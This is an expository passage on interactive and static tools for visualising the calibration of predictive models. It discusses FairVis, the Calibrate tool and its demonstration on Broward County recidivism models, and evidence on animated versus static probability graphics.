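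Interactive tools suit people who want to explore the data themselves. FairVis, a dashboard from 2019, lets users compare measures such as accuracy and false positive rate across subgroups. Kelly and Smyth point out that it doesn't show how a model's own estimate of its accuracy varies with a variable. Calibrate, a tool by Xenopoulos and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. The user drags across a range of a feature's histogram, such as ages above 45, and the tool draws a reliability diagram for those cases, with a histogram of their predictions underneath. It runs in Jupyter notebooks, where the four practitioners already worked.

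Xenopoulos and colleagues demonstrated it on models that predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend. Without age as an input, all three of their models overstated the risk for defendants over 45. Adding age improved calibration for this group and hardly changed accuracy. But the researchers chose the group after noticing age differences in the same test data, and they rightly describe such examples as starting points for hypotheses. Each new range a user selects is another comparison, so a finding from such a tool needs to be confirmed on new cases, just like a finding from screening many covariates.

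For lay readers, a static figure is the safer choice at present. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on a systematic review of health communication, finds too little research to recommend the alternatives. However, in Hofman and colleagues' second experiment, animated plots that showed one possible outcome after another reduced errors more than rescaling the axis did. A hospital that wants to use such a display could first test it on its own staff against the table of age bands.
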